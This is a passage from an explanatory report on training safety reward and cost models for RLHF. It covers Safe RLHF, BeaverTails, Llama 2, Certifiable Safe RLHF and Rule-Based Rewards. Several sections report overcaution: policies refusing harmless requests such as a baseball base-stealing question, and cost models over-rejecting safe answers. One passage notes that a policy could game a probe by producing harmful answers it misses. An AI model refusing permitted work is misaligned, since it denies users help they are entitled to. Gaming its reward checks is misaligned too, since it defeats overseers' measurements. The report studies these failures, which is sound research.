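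Combining several qualities into one score can shrink the variance further. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) sampled 16 completions per prompt and had a language-model judge grade them on several groups of criteria. The combined score had a variance of 0.10, compared with 0.20 for instruction following alone. Mixing helpfulness with harmlessness probably has the same effect, since Tanwar and Atanasova's mixed reward models had smaller margins.

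Multiplying every score by 10 would multiply their variance by 100, but Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that rescaling didn't change their results. A gradient estimated from a few samples is noisy, and rescaling increases the noise along with the signal.

Choosing different prompts is more promising. If a jailbreak makes the policy comply 20% of the time, a margin of 2 gives a reward variance of 0.64, about 16 times the variance for a request it complies with 1% of the time. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes how developers already do something similar on tasks with checkable answers, either by dropping prompts that the policy nearly always passes or fails or by sampling prompts in proportion to their reward variance.

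### Testing the theory on language models

For their main experiment, Razin and colleagues treated ArmoRM's scores as true quality and trained reward models to imitate its preferences. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. The reward models differed in how many of their training prompts came with completions from the policy rather than from other models. They put all the reward models' scores on a common scale before measuring variance.

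| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's completions | Accuracy on other models' completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with own completions | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

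A benchmark of other models' answers would rank the 0% model first among the five trained models, although it was the least accurate on the policy's own completions and separated them the least. Training on the policy's completions improved both accuracy and separation.

Training on the perfect ranker with compressed scores raised true quality much more slowly than training on less accurate models. In the first few passes through the prompts, training on an imperfect reward model could raise ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. After one pass, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on other models' completions. The negative correlation partly reflects the artificial perfect ranker, and Razin and colleagues caution that the relationship depends on which reward models are compared. An average of variance and accuracy was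 the best predictor of the gain, with a correlation of 0.94.

Accuracy matters more as training continues, because an inaccurate score eventually leads the policy away from true quality. Razin and colleagues found a version of this when they tested four public reward models on several Pythia and Llama policies. The least accurate one on RewardBench had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own score the most, but without a matching rise in true quality. The best reward model for improving true quality differed between policies.

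### Refitting the reward model during training

A reward model that fits the starting policy may stop fitting as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a formal argument for this. If a reward model can't represent human judgement exactly, it learns the approximation that works best on its training text. Another approximation may work better once the policy produces different text, so even unlimited preference data from the starting policy doesn't guarantee that training will reach the best policy.

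The obvious response is to update the reward model too. Malik and colleagues note that Anthropic and Meta had already retrained reward models as their policies improved. In *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, Krishna and Sahoo (2024) tried filtered reward fine-tuning, which reuses old labels instead of collecting new ones.

The method pauses PPO and has the current policy answer the prompts in an existing preference dataset. A second model compares the writing style of each answer with that of the preferred and rejected answers to the same prompt. The method keeps the 2,000 pairs closest to the policy's style, fine-tunes the reward model on them, and resumes PPO. A pair reinforces what the policy already does if the policy writes like the preferred answer, and discourages it if the policy writes like the rejected one.

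Krishna and Sahoo tested four ways of choosing pairs, using GPT-2 medium (345 million parameters) and HH-RLHF. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 1,000 comparisons for each result below. The two baselines used ordinary PPO with reward models trained on 2,000 or 75,000 random pairs. Each cell shows the win rate after the first and second rounds.

| Pairs kept | Against 2,000 random pairs | Against 75,000 random pairs |
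|---|---|---|
| Both answers close to the policy's style | 54%, 55% | 38%, 41% |
| Half by preferred answer, half by rejected | 50%, 53% | 36%, 55% |
| Rejected answer close | 53%, 57% | 37%, 55% |
| Preferred answer close | 56%, 59% | 40%, 41% |

Two of the four versions beat the large baseline with only 4,000 records in total. The pairs selected in the second round were partly different, with 51% to 71% of the prompts carried over, so the selection adapted as the policy changed.

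These results are encouraging but uncertain. Sampling error is about 3 points either way, and the ranking changes with the baseline. Choosing by the preferred answer did best against the small baseline but lost to the large one, while the even split did worst against the small baseline but beat the large one. The second round also included more PPO training, which may account for some of the improvement.

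The evaluation covered only helpfulness, and the filter could work badly for safety because it selects by style. If a policy usually refuses, the filter will tend to choose pairs containing similar refusals, which may be little help in judging the harmful answers the policy occasionally writes.

Later work updates the reward model continuously. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates between updating the reward model and the policy, using simulated human choices between the policy's latest completions. This outperformed both RLHF trained on preferences gathered in advance and updating the policy directly without a reward model. But refitting can make training unstable. With earlier algorithms of this kind, performance improved for a while and then got much worse. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) also updates the reward model during reinforcement learning, using the policy's own responses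 as self-supervised training data.

### Off-the-shelf reward models that worked

Some reward models have improved policies they were not built for. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), PPO with the general reward model POLAR-7B raised a Llama 3.1 policy's average on 20 benchmarks by 9.0%. The smaller POLAR-1.8B scored about the same on preference tests but was much less effective in training, so accuracy was again a poor predictor of training results. Amazon's Rufus-Air team also improved a GLM policy's chat and writing scores with a public Skywork reward model built on Qwen3.

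*Chasing the Tail* (2025) gives some evidence that the policy's own completions matter even when the reward model and the policy come from different model families. Its reward models came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and its policy from Qwen3 8B. GPT-4.1 labelled pairs of completions from either the policy or the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and later judged the trained policies.

| Completions used to train the reward model | Policy's win rate | HealthBench score |
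|---|---|---|
| The policy's own | 26.8% | 0.3036 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's | 22.4% | 0.2798 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.3032 |

Adding Gemini's completions to the policy's own raised the win rate but not the score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. The paper suggests that Gemini's completions may have taught the reward model superficial features that GPT-4.1 happens to favor.

A reward model therefore doesn't need to share the policy's lineage to be useful in training. The sharp drop in *RewardBench 2* came from one policy and three mismatched reward models, and all three still left the policy slightly above its starting score. The case for training the reward model on the policy's own completions is stronger, because it is supported by Razin and colleagues' controlled experiment and by a result with a policy and reward model from different families.

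These successes don't show that a downloaded reward model will work for safety, because POLAR's benchmarks cover general tasks, instruction following, coding, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge, and the Rufus-Air evaluation didn't cover safety either. Before a long training run, a developer can test the reward model on the policy's own outputs by sampling several completions for each of a few hundred dangerous and harmless prompts and having people label them under the content rules. If the scores rank the completions in line with the labels, and the score gaps between safe and harmful completions are larger than those caused by style, the reward model may fit well enough. If every sample for a prompt is a refusal, the test can't show whether the reward model would give a harmful answer a low score, so the developer needs harder prompts.

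## How a tailored safety reward model is trained, and what it costs

If a downloaded reward model fails that test, a developer can train a safety reward model for the specific policy. The developer writes content rules, gathers prompts, samples the policy's answers and pays people to label them, then trains the reward model from a related checkpoint and tests it on fresh answers. Once reinforcement learning has changed the policy, the developer has to repeat much of this work.

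In 2023, Meta and a team at Peking University each described in detail how to train a tailored safety reward model. Their models are now old, so developers today can learn more from their procedures than from their accuracy figures.

### From content rules to labelled answers

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is a safety dataset built around 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. Labelers read each question and answer together and mark the answer safe only if the exchange poses no risk in any category. For example, "I agree" is harmless on its own but unsafe as a reply to a user who has just repeated an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

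The rules also cover cases where labelers couldn't guess the right label. The team checks facts only where they bear on safety, law or morality, so a false answer about how much salt a person can safely eat counts as unsafe, while a false account of what happened on 6 January 2021 counts as safe.

The questions came from more than 28,000 red-team prompts, which people write to provoke harmful answers. For the first release, the team had Alpaca-7B, a small open model with little safety training, write several answers to each of about 7,700 prompts. Labelers called 57% of those answers unsafe, so the dataset had plenty of both safe and unsafe examples. A model that already refuses nearly everything would produce too few unsafe answers, and its developer would need jailbreaks or an older checkpoint to get them.

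A model trained only on red-team prompts could favour refusals even for harmless requests, as Tanwar and Atanasova's harmless-only models did, so developers also need borderline and harmless prompts. For *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) included prompts unrelated to safety and adjusted the mix before each round of training.

Labelers first marked each answer safe or unsafe, then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness ranking ignores law and morality, so a detailed crime plan ranks above a vague one. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe answer must rank above every unsafe one. A bare refusal counts as safe, but an answer that adds advice, facts or legal grounds ranks as safer. These labels can therefore train a model to favor safe partial help over a bare refusal.

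Labelers also agreed with each other more often when they ranked helpfulness and safety separately. In Dai and colleagues' study, they agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons, but on only 61.7% when they had to give one overall preference.

Getting usable labels still took months. Ji and colleagues hired 70 labelers from a pool of about 200, and each had to match the researchers' answers on at least 90% of a test. Even so, the researchers rejected every batch in the first two weeks. The labelers and researchers disagreed about to what extent a wrong answer counts as harmful, and about topics such as gun control and the legalisation of marijuana. The researchers then split the safety judgement into 14 yes-or-no questions. Over two months, the labelers' agreement with the researchers rose from 60–70% to around 90%.

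In the larger version of BeaverTails, two labelers gave the same safe-or-unsafe label 81.7% of the time, but they still agreed on which of two answers was less harmful only 60.9% of the time. If labelers were equally likely to disagree on every pair, even a perfect reward model would match only about 73% of new labels on which answer was less harmful. The team's own model scored about 74% on the smaller first release, so more training on similar labels might have improved its measured accuracy very little.

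### Meta's safety reward model

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger process, with more than 1.4 million comparisons for helpfulness and safety combined. Meta's annotators wrote their own prompts and chose between two answers from different variants of the model. For safety, they wrote adversarial prompts and also recorded whether each answer was safe. In 18% of the safety pairs, the preferred answer was safe and the other wasn't. Both were safe in 47% and both unsafe in 35%. The team left out pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

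Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Both started from checkpoints of the chat model so that they would share its knowledge. Touvron and colleagues thought that a reward model without that knowledge might favour invented facts.

The safety reward model was trained on 90% safety comparisons, from Meta and from Anthropic's public harmlessness data, and 10% helpfulness comparisons. The helpfulness comparisons especially improved accuracy on pairs in which both answers were safe. Safety comparisons help little with those pairs because they mostly train a model to avoid harm.

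The table shows how often each reward model matched the annotators on Meta's safety test, grouped by how strongly the annotators preferred their choice.

| Chosen answer was | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3 | 89.9 |
| Better | 76.3 | 73.2 |
| Slightly better | 65.7 | 63.8 |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 55.3 | 54.5 |
| All pairs | 64.5 | 62.8 |

The safety model's overall score of 64.5% is well below the scores above 90% on RewardBench 2, but the two tests measure different things. In 82% of Meta's safety pairs, both answers were safe or both were unsafe, so telling safe answers from unsafe ones wasn't enough to identify the one annotators preferred. When annotators saw a large difference between the answers, the safety model was right 94.3% of the time.

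The separate safety model did only modestly better than the helpfulness model, by less than 2 points overall, although it made only slightly more than half as many errors on the clearest pairs. The helpfulness model had also been trained on some of Meta's safety data. Tailoring the models to Meta's rules and answers seems to have mattered more than training a separate one for safety. GPT-4 scored 58.1% on the same test and a public reward model from OpenAssistant scored 53.4%, both below Meta's helpfulness model.

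Annotators delivered new comparisons every week. Before each round of tuning, Meta collected comparisons of answers from the latest version of the policy, to keep the reward model accurate. The policy went through five versions this way. Meta also kept the public preference data it had used at the start, and saw no sign that the answers from other models in that data did any harm.

### A cost model with a fixed zero

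A reward model trained only on comparisons has no fixed zero, so its scores can't show whether a single answer is harmful. Dai and colleagues solved this by using both kinds of label. Their model is a cost model, in which higher scores mean more harm. Write $C(x,y)$ for the cost, $y_1$ for the more harmful answer in a pair and $y_2$ for the less harmful one. Each answer also has a sign $s$, which is $+1$ if labelers called it harmful and $-1$ if they called it harmless. The loss for one pair is

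$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_1)-C(x,y_2)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_1\,C(x,y_1)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_2\,C(x,y_2)\big).$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The other two push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. They compare each answer with an imaginary one on the boundary, whose cost is zero.

Suppose a bomb design has a cost of 2 and a refusal a cost of −1. The three terms of the loss are about 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31, for a total of 0.49. If we add 4 to both costs, the first term doesn't change because the margin is still 3. But the refusal now has a cost of 3, which is on the wrong side of zero, and the total loss rises to about 3.1. An ordinary reward model's loss would be the same for both sets of scores.

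The cost model and the separate helpfulness model both started from LLaMA-7B, the pre-trained model that Alpaca-7B is also based on. In the first round, the cost model ranked 74.5% of test pairs correctly and gave 95.6% of answers scores with the correct sign.

### Balancing helpfulness against cost

With two models, the developer has to decide how much harm should count against helpfulness. The simplest way is to multiply the cost by a fixed weight and subtract it from the reward. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights from 0.01 to 100. The low weights favored helpfulness too much, and the high ones favored harmlessness too much. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better, but they improved the policy less than a weight that changed during training.

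Their method treats safety as a limit on the average cost. Let $J_R$ be the policy's average reward for helpfulness and $J_C$ the amount by which its average cost exceeds the limit. Training solves

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\,J_C(\theta)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights and $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of harm. The algorithm updates them in turn. It raises $\lambda$ while the average cost is over the limit and lowers it once the policy is safe enough.

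Suppose a bomb design scores 3 for helpfulness and 4 for harmfulness, while a refusal scores −1 and −2. If λ is the weight on harmfulness, the combined scores are $3-4\lambda$ and $-1+2\lambda$, so the refusal scores higher once $\lambda$ passes two thirds. If the policy keeps producing bomb designs, $\lambda$ rises past that point and training starts to favour refusal.

A limit on the average cost still allows some harmful answers. If every safe answer has a cost of −4 and every harmful one a cost of 5, a policy can meet a limit of zero while giving harmful answers 44% of the time. Dai and colleagues used a limit of zero in the first round and −3 in the next two. With the same costs, a limit of −3 allows harmful answers at most 11% of the time.

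### Three rounds of training

The team repeated the process three times, producing policies called Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round, they sampled responses from the current policy, collected new labels, trained new reward and cost models, and ran PPO. From the second round on, they also attacked the latest policy and added prompts that exposed new weaknesses.

Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the team's evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% for Beaver-v3, the final policy. In human comparisons, Beaver-v3's Elo rating, a score fitted to wins and losses, was 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. These gaps imply that people would prefer Beaver-v3's answer about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% of the time for harmlessness.

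This is a large improvement, but Alpaca-7B gave harmful answers to about half of the prompts, and today's developers rarely start with a model that unsafe. The team also wrote or selected the evaluation prompts, and some came from the same red-teaming sessions that supplied training prompts. None of these measures counts refusals of harmless requests.

The cost models' accuracy shows how the task changed as the policy improved. Each row covers test data from that round.

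| Round | Helpfulness ranking | Harm ranking | Safe or harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.1 | 74.5 | 95.6 |
| 2 | 75.7 | 76.1 | 84.5 |
| 3 | 77.3 | 74.2 | 85.9 |

The cost model ranked answers about as well as before, but its error rate in classifying them as safe or harmful rose from about 4% to about 15%. This is probably because the answers to the new red-team prompts came from a policy that had already learned to avoid blatant harm, which made them harder to classify than Alpaca's.

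In *BeaverTails*, a comparison of training methods suggests which choices mattered. GPT-4 compared each trained policy with Alpaca-7B and recorded these win rates.

| Training signal | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward and cost models | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| Reward model and 14 harm classifiers, highest probability | 74.0% | 64.5% |
| Reward model and 14 harm classifiers, average probability | 69.4% | 59.1% |
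| One ranking that mixed both qualities | 65.1% | 68.6% |
| HH-RLHF data | 64.9% | 66.2% |

The cost model did much better than the classifiers, even though both learned from the same team's harm labels. A classifier's probability is close to 0 or 1 for most answers, so it may barely reward the policy for a slightly safer answer. Averaging 14 classifiers is also a problem because an answer that is extremely dangerous in one category can have a lower average than one that is mildly objectionable in several.

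### The case against ranking harmless answers

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the cost model should be a classifier. Their main objection to the ranking term is that it requires one answer in a pair to have a higher cost even when both are harmless. They claim that many such comparisons can push a harmless answer's cost above zero.

They support this with a small calculation. In it, one harmless answer has a fixed cost of −0.9, and labelers always rank a second harmless answer as more harmful. Five answers to a prompt give ten possible comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons outweigh the labels. The best cost for the second answer is then about 0.1, which classifies it as harmful.

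But the calculation doesn't match the published Safe RLHF loss, which includes two label terms for every comparison, so the ratio of labels to comparisons stays the same as comparisons are added. Redoing the calculation with one label term for the second answer in each comparison gives that answer an optimal cost of −0.45, which correctly classifies it as harmless. More generally, at a cost of zero or above, the label terms lower a harmless answer's cost more strongly than comparisons with other harmless answers raise it. A trained network can still classify a harmless answer as harmful, but the formula doesn't make this inevitable.

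Ranking harmless answers by cost can also teach a policy to refuse harmless questions. Suppose a full history of bombs scores 3 for helpfulness and has a cost of −2, while a refusal scores −1 and has a cost of −3. Both costs are below zero, so both answers count as safe. But the combined scores are $3+2\lambda$ and $-1+3\lambda$, so the refusal scores higher once the weight on harm, $\lambda$, exceeds 4. If the policy gives many harmful answers to other prompts, training could raise $\lambda$ above 4, and the policy could start refusing history questions. A classifier that gave both answers a cost near zero would avoid this.

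The second objection is that the cost model reacts to alarming words. In one example, a user asks how a character in a novel could realistically pick a lock, and the answer is to call a locksmith. The Safe RLHF cost model scored this answer as unsafe. It also gave an unsafe score to an answer that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical" and told the user not to attempt it.

Pandit and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe, many of them chosen to separate sensitive words from harmful content. They then compared both cost models on 1,000 prompts, and people checked the answers each model accepted as safe.

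| Answers written by | Cost model | Accepted as safe | People agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF policy | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 |
| Safe RLHF policy | New classifier | 786 | 714 |
| New policy | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 |
| New policy | New classifier | 898 | 842 |

When either model accepted an answer, people agreed more than 90% of the time, but the models differed in what they rejected. The Safe RLHF cost model must have rejected at least 628 answers from its own policy that people considered safe. The new classifier's roughly eightfold advantage appears to be in how many answers it accepted as safe, although the paper describes it as efficiency at identifying unsafe responses.

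The XSTest results show severe over-rejection, but not that alarming words caused it. The old cost model scored 0.07 on the Safe RLHF policy's answers, compared with 0.89 for human judges. It was rarely correct about either refusals of harmful requests or answers to harmless ones. Sensitivity to alarming words could explain this, but so could a cut-off in the wrong place. Dai and colleagues had measured 86% accuracy on safe-or-harmful labels for a cost model trained on all three rounds. A model that rejected nearly nine in ten safe answers couldn't reach that figure unless very few of the test answers were safe.

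The new method also changes how training uses the cost. In place of a moving price, it maximises

$$J_R(\theta) - \lambda\,\max\{J_C(\theta),\,0\}$$

with a fixed $\lambda$, so harm carries a penalty only while the average cost is above the limit. Pandit and colleagues prove that at the best solution the average cost exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$, provided that $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. If the largest reward is 10 and the permitted excess is 0.1, $\lambda$ must be at least 100. Their proof also relies on the average reward not being negative, and without that condition the required penalty doubles.

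The "certifiable" guarantee is therefore weaker than it sounds. It applies to the average cost, as measured by the cost model, at an optimum that real training may not reach. It doesn't certify any single answer, and a harmful answer that the classifier misses doesn't count against the limit.

The new policy did better than Safe RLHF, though by less than some of the paper's figures suggest. On 120 jailbreak prompts, 106 of the new policy's answers were rated safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's, but the ratings came from the new cost model, which the new policy had been trained against. On 1,172 prompts, human judges found the new policy's answer less harmful 677 times and Safe RLHF's 455 times, with 40 ties. They found the new policy's answer more helpful 602 times and Safe RLHF's 503 times.

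These comparisons can't separate the effect of the classifier from that of the fixed penalty, because the team changed both at once. They also don't contradict the earlier result in *BeaverTails*, where ranking beat classification, because *BeaverTails* used 14 classifiers rather than a single one trained on carefully chosen hard cases. Which examples are labelled may matter more than whether the model ranks or classifies them.

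### Labelling and computing costs

There are few public figures on the cost of labelling safety data, and they are old. *Safer-Instruct* (Shi, Chen and Zhao, 2023) cites at least $60,000 in crowdworker pay for Anthropic's red-team dataset of about 40,000 instances, or roughly $1.50 each.

At that rate, the 166,800 preferences in PKU-SafeRLHF, a related dataset from Peking University, would cost about $250,000, and Meta's 1.4 million comparisons about $2.1 million. These figures are illustrations, not estimates of what either team paid. Writing a red-team conversation takes longer than choosing between two short answers, but many of Meta's comparisons involved long conversations.

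Wages give another check on the scale. Ji and colleagues report average pay of $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, roughly 2 to 2.6 times Beijing's minimum wage. If 70 people worked full time for two months at those rates, they would earn between $170,000 and $220,000 in total. That excludes the data company's own charges and the time of the researchers, who checked at least 10% of each batch and met with the company almost daily for part of the project.

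Labeling costs rise with the number of labels per answer and the number of rounds of data collection. Each answer in the larger BeaverTails dataset received an average of 3.34 safety labels, which reveals disagreement but more than triples the cost of that stage. Refreshing the data requires a new batch of labels every round. Old labels remain somewhat useful, as Meta found with public data, but they can't be used to measure how well the reward model judges the latest policy.

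Training the reward model costs far less than labelling the data. Buyl and colleagues trained each of theirs on two A100 processors in about 24 hours. Even at an assumed price of $5 per processor-hour, that would cost $240, about a thousandth of the illustrative labelling bill for PKU-SafeRLHF. A developer who tries several training settings, as Malik and colleagues did, would pay for many such runs and still spend far less than on labels.

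Reinforcement learning needs more computing power than that. PPO in Safe RLHF uses the policy, a frozen copy, a reward model and a cost model, each with about 7 billion parameters, as well as networks that predict future reward and cost. Meta limited this kind of computation by running rejection sampling only on its 70-billion-parameter policy and then fine-tuning the smaller policies on the highest-scoring answers. One sampling run could then supply training data for several models, although the smaller ones were trained on answers they hadn't generated.

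### Cheaper routes

The simplest way to save money is to collect fewer but harder examples. The 2,500 labelled answers in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* would cost less than $4,000 at $1.50 each. However, the labels don't distinguish levels of severity, and Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that such a small set can't cover the range of unsafe behaviour that a deployed model will meet.

Synthetic data replaces most of the human work. Shi and colleagues started with existing harmful text, such as hate speech and posts from online forums. They trained a LLaMA model to take an answer and write a question that could have prompted it. GPT-4 then discarded the questions that were safe to answer and wrote a good reply to each of the rest. The harmful text became the rejected answer in each pair. Filtering left 10,254 of about 22,000 pairs. One of the researchers checked 200 of them and found 96% valid.

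They used the pairs to train Alpaca with DPO, adding an equal number of ordinary questions where the rejected answer was a refusal. The preferred answers to harmful questions were written by GPT-4 in one version and were all the same one-sentence refusal in the other. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4 judged safe on 300 prompts from each of three sources, and a score out of 10 for general conversation.

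| Policy | HH-RLHF | BeaverTails | Synthetic | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 48.0 | 53.0 | 17.7 | 4.43 |
| Beaver-v1 | 96.3 | 87.7 | 25.7 | 4.55 |
| Alpaca with HH-RLHF pairs | 86.0 | 81.7 | 47.7 | 3.03 |
| Alpaca with synthetic pairs, GPT-4 replies | 94.7 | 90.0 | 73.0 | 4.78 |
| Alpaca with synthetic pairs, fixed refusal | 94.7 | 93.7 | 96.7 | 4.63 |

On HH-RLHF and BeaverTails prompts, training on synthetic pairs worked about as well as training on the far more expensive human labels behind Beaver-v1. The synthetic pairs did much better only on prompts generated by the same process as the training data. The policies also scored well on conversation, which suggests they hadn't begun refusing everything, but those scores don't measure how the policies treat harmless requests that sound dangerous.

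Nobody trained a reward model on these pairs, and they would have weaknesses as training data. The rejected answers are people's posts rather than the policy's own mistakes, so a reward model might learn to recognise forum writing. If every safe answer to a harmful question were the same sentence, the model could learn to recognise that sentence without learning anything about harm. The pairs also depend on GPT-4's content rules, which it didn't apply consistently. GPT-4 had flagged every question in the synthetic test as unsafe to answer, but later judged only 59.7% of its own replies to be safe.

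A developer can also use a probe instead of a separate reward model. A probe is a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations as the policy processes an answer. Training one takes little computing power because the policy's weights stay fixed, and scoring an answer doesn't require a second large model. The probe still needs labelled examples, and when fine-tuning later changes the policy's weights, the same activations may no longer mean the same thing. A policy rewarded for low probe scores could also learn to produce harmful answers that the probe doesn't recognise.

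User feedback costs almost nothing to collect and comes from real conversations with the current policy, but it can favour harmful answers. Someone who asks for a bomb design may rate the response highly if it provides one and badly if it refuses. Most users leave no rating, and those who do may not be typical. A developer could correct for some of that imbalance by estimating who tends to leave feedback, but the ratings would still measure users' satisfaction rather than harm.

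Best-of-N selection replaces reinforcement learning with extra computation in each conversation. Pandit and colleagues had the policy generate ten answers to each prompt and chose the one with the best balance of scores from the reward and cost models. They report that more than 90% of the chosen answers were safe, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF. Every user's question then requires ten answers and twenty scores, so the method suits a low-volume product better than a popular one. The reward and cost models also stay in use after training, when users' prompts may differ from any that the labelers saw.

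## Written rules, classifiers and language-model judges as the reward

A reward model trained on comparisons learns the content rules only from examples, so if a developer changes a rule, a model trained on the old labels still learns the old rule. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a case at OpenAI in which some annotators ranking answers about self-harm favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help users in other countries. Correcting such a problem usually means relabelling the data or collecting more.

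The alternative is to write down the content rules and have a model check each completion against them while the policy trains. Anthropic's Constitutional AI had already replaced many human labels with a model's judgements, but its principles were as general as "choose the response that is less harmful". The model therefore had to determine what was harmful, whereas OpenAI's method leaves much less to the model's judgement.

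### Rule-Based Rewards, step by step

OpenAI has used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4, according to its paper *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*. The method begins by sorting requests by the type of response they should get. Requests for criminal advice, hateful content or extremist material get a hard refusal, which is a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. A user who expresses an intention to self-harm or asks how to do it gets a soft refusal, which is more sympathetic. Harmless requests get an answer, including those that only mention a harmful subject, such as a question about the history of bombs.

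The developer then breaks good and bad behaviour into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a completion. Mu and colleagues used 21, including "contains a short apology", "uses judgmental language" and "contains disallowed content". For each response type, rules rank the possible combinations of true and false propositions. When the response type is a hard refusal, a brief apologetic refusal ranks above a judgmental one, and both rank above a completion with disallowed content.

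A language-model judge, which Mu and colleagues call the grader, reads the prompt and the completion and answers yes or no to one proposition at a time. The probability it gives to "yes" becomes a number $\phi_i$. The total reward adds these numbers, each with a weight $w_i$, to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = R_{\text{helpful}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

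To set the weights, the team had a model write four completions of known quality for each of about 6,700 prompts. For a dangerous request, these might be one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one harmful answer. For a better completion $a$ and a worse one $b$, the fitting procedure minimises

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(x,b) - R_{\text{total}}(x,a)\big),$$

which is zero once the better completion leads by at least 1. Suppose the weights are +1 for refusing, −2 for judgmental language and −5 for disallowed content, and the grader is certain of every answer.

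| Completion for "Design a bomb" | Helpfulness score | Added by the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, polite refusal | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Judgmental refusal | 0.5 | +1 − 2 | −0.5 |
| Working design | 3 | −5 | −2 |

The helpfulness score alone ranks the three completions in reverse order. Adding the rules corrects the order and puts each completion 1.5 above the next, so the loss is zero and training has no reason to increase the weights further. This keeps the rules from outweighing the helpfulness score where that score is useful, such as in judging the quality of a permitted answer.

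Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per response type were enough. People labelled only 518 completions, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions.

Before any reinforcement learning, Mu and colleagues compared the rewards for ideal refusals, flawed refusals and disallowed content. The helpfulness reward model's scores for the three overlapped, and adding the rules separated them in the right order. The overlap is limited evidence against general-purpose reward models, because the helpfulness data contained no unsafe requests, whereas public preference datasets usually contain some.

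### Results against human feedback

Mu and colleagues compared three policies of roughly GPT-4's size. The first learned only from helpfulness data. The second also learned from comparisons by annotators who had worked with similar safety rules for months. The third used the rules. Researchers on the team judged the completions without seeing which policy wrote them.

| Training | Avoided unsafe content | Didn't refuse allowed requests | F1 |
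|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| Human safety comparisons | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two rates, $2ab/(a+b)$, so a policy that refuses everything gets zero. The lead over human feedback is clear, but the 1.3-point lead over the helpfulness baseline could easily be chance, since the two scores have standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8.

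The baseline does much worse on harder prompts. Mu and colleagues took 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, and graded the policies' answers with Meta's classifier Llama Guard 2. It passed 85.7% of the baseline's answers, 95.2% of the rule-trained policy's and 98.8% of the human-feedback policy's. The rule-trained policy was about four times as likely as the human-feedback policy to give an answer the classifier rejected. F1 counts refusing a harmless question as heavily as answering a harmful one, so a developer who considers harmful answers worse might reasonably prefer the human-feedback policy.

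The human-feedback policy refused to give the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball. An earlier version had refused every allowed request in the evaluation, and the team traced this to its comparison data. Only a third of the data for allowed requests included a refusal as a bad answer, so refusals appeared as the good answer about three times as often as the bad one. Safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, but they raised its scores for refusing harmless requests almost to the level of its scores for helping. The team repaired the data by adding a refusal as a bad answer for every allowed request, and the table shows the repaired version.

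A written rule against refusing allowed requests doesn't depend on such a balance, because the grader can give a lower score whenever the policy refuses an allowed request during training.

In tests on a smaller policy, the rules also improved reward models with existing faults. The paper's table of raw results seems to have two column headings swapped, because its figures match the paper's other results only if the headings are switched back. With the headings switched back, adding the rules to the reward model trained on human safety comparisons raised the share of allowed requests answered from 75.3% to 91.7%, but lowered the share of completions without unsafe content from 99.3% to 96.2%. With a reward model trained on outdated safety data, which sometimes preferred unsafe answers, adding the rules raised the share without unsafe content from 80.1% to 90.8% and hardly changed over-refusal.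 The paper's text reports a 10% cut in over-refusal in this second case, but that figure appears to come from the wrong column.

By the same measure, a policy trained with only 518 human-labelled completions was about as safe as the rule-trained policy, but it refused 28.5% of allowed requests, while the rule-trained policy refused 6.3%. Different people labelled the two sets, so Mu and colleagues treat this as a rough estimate.

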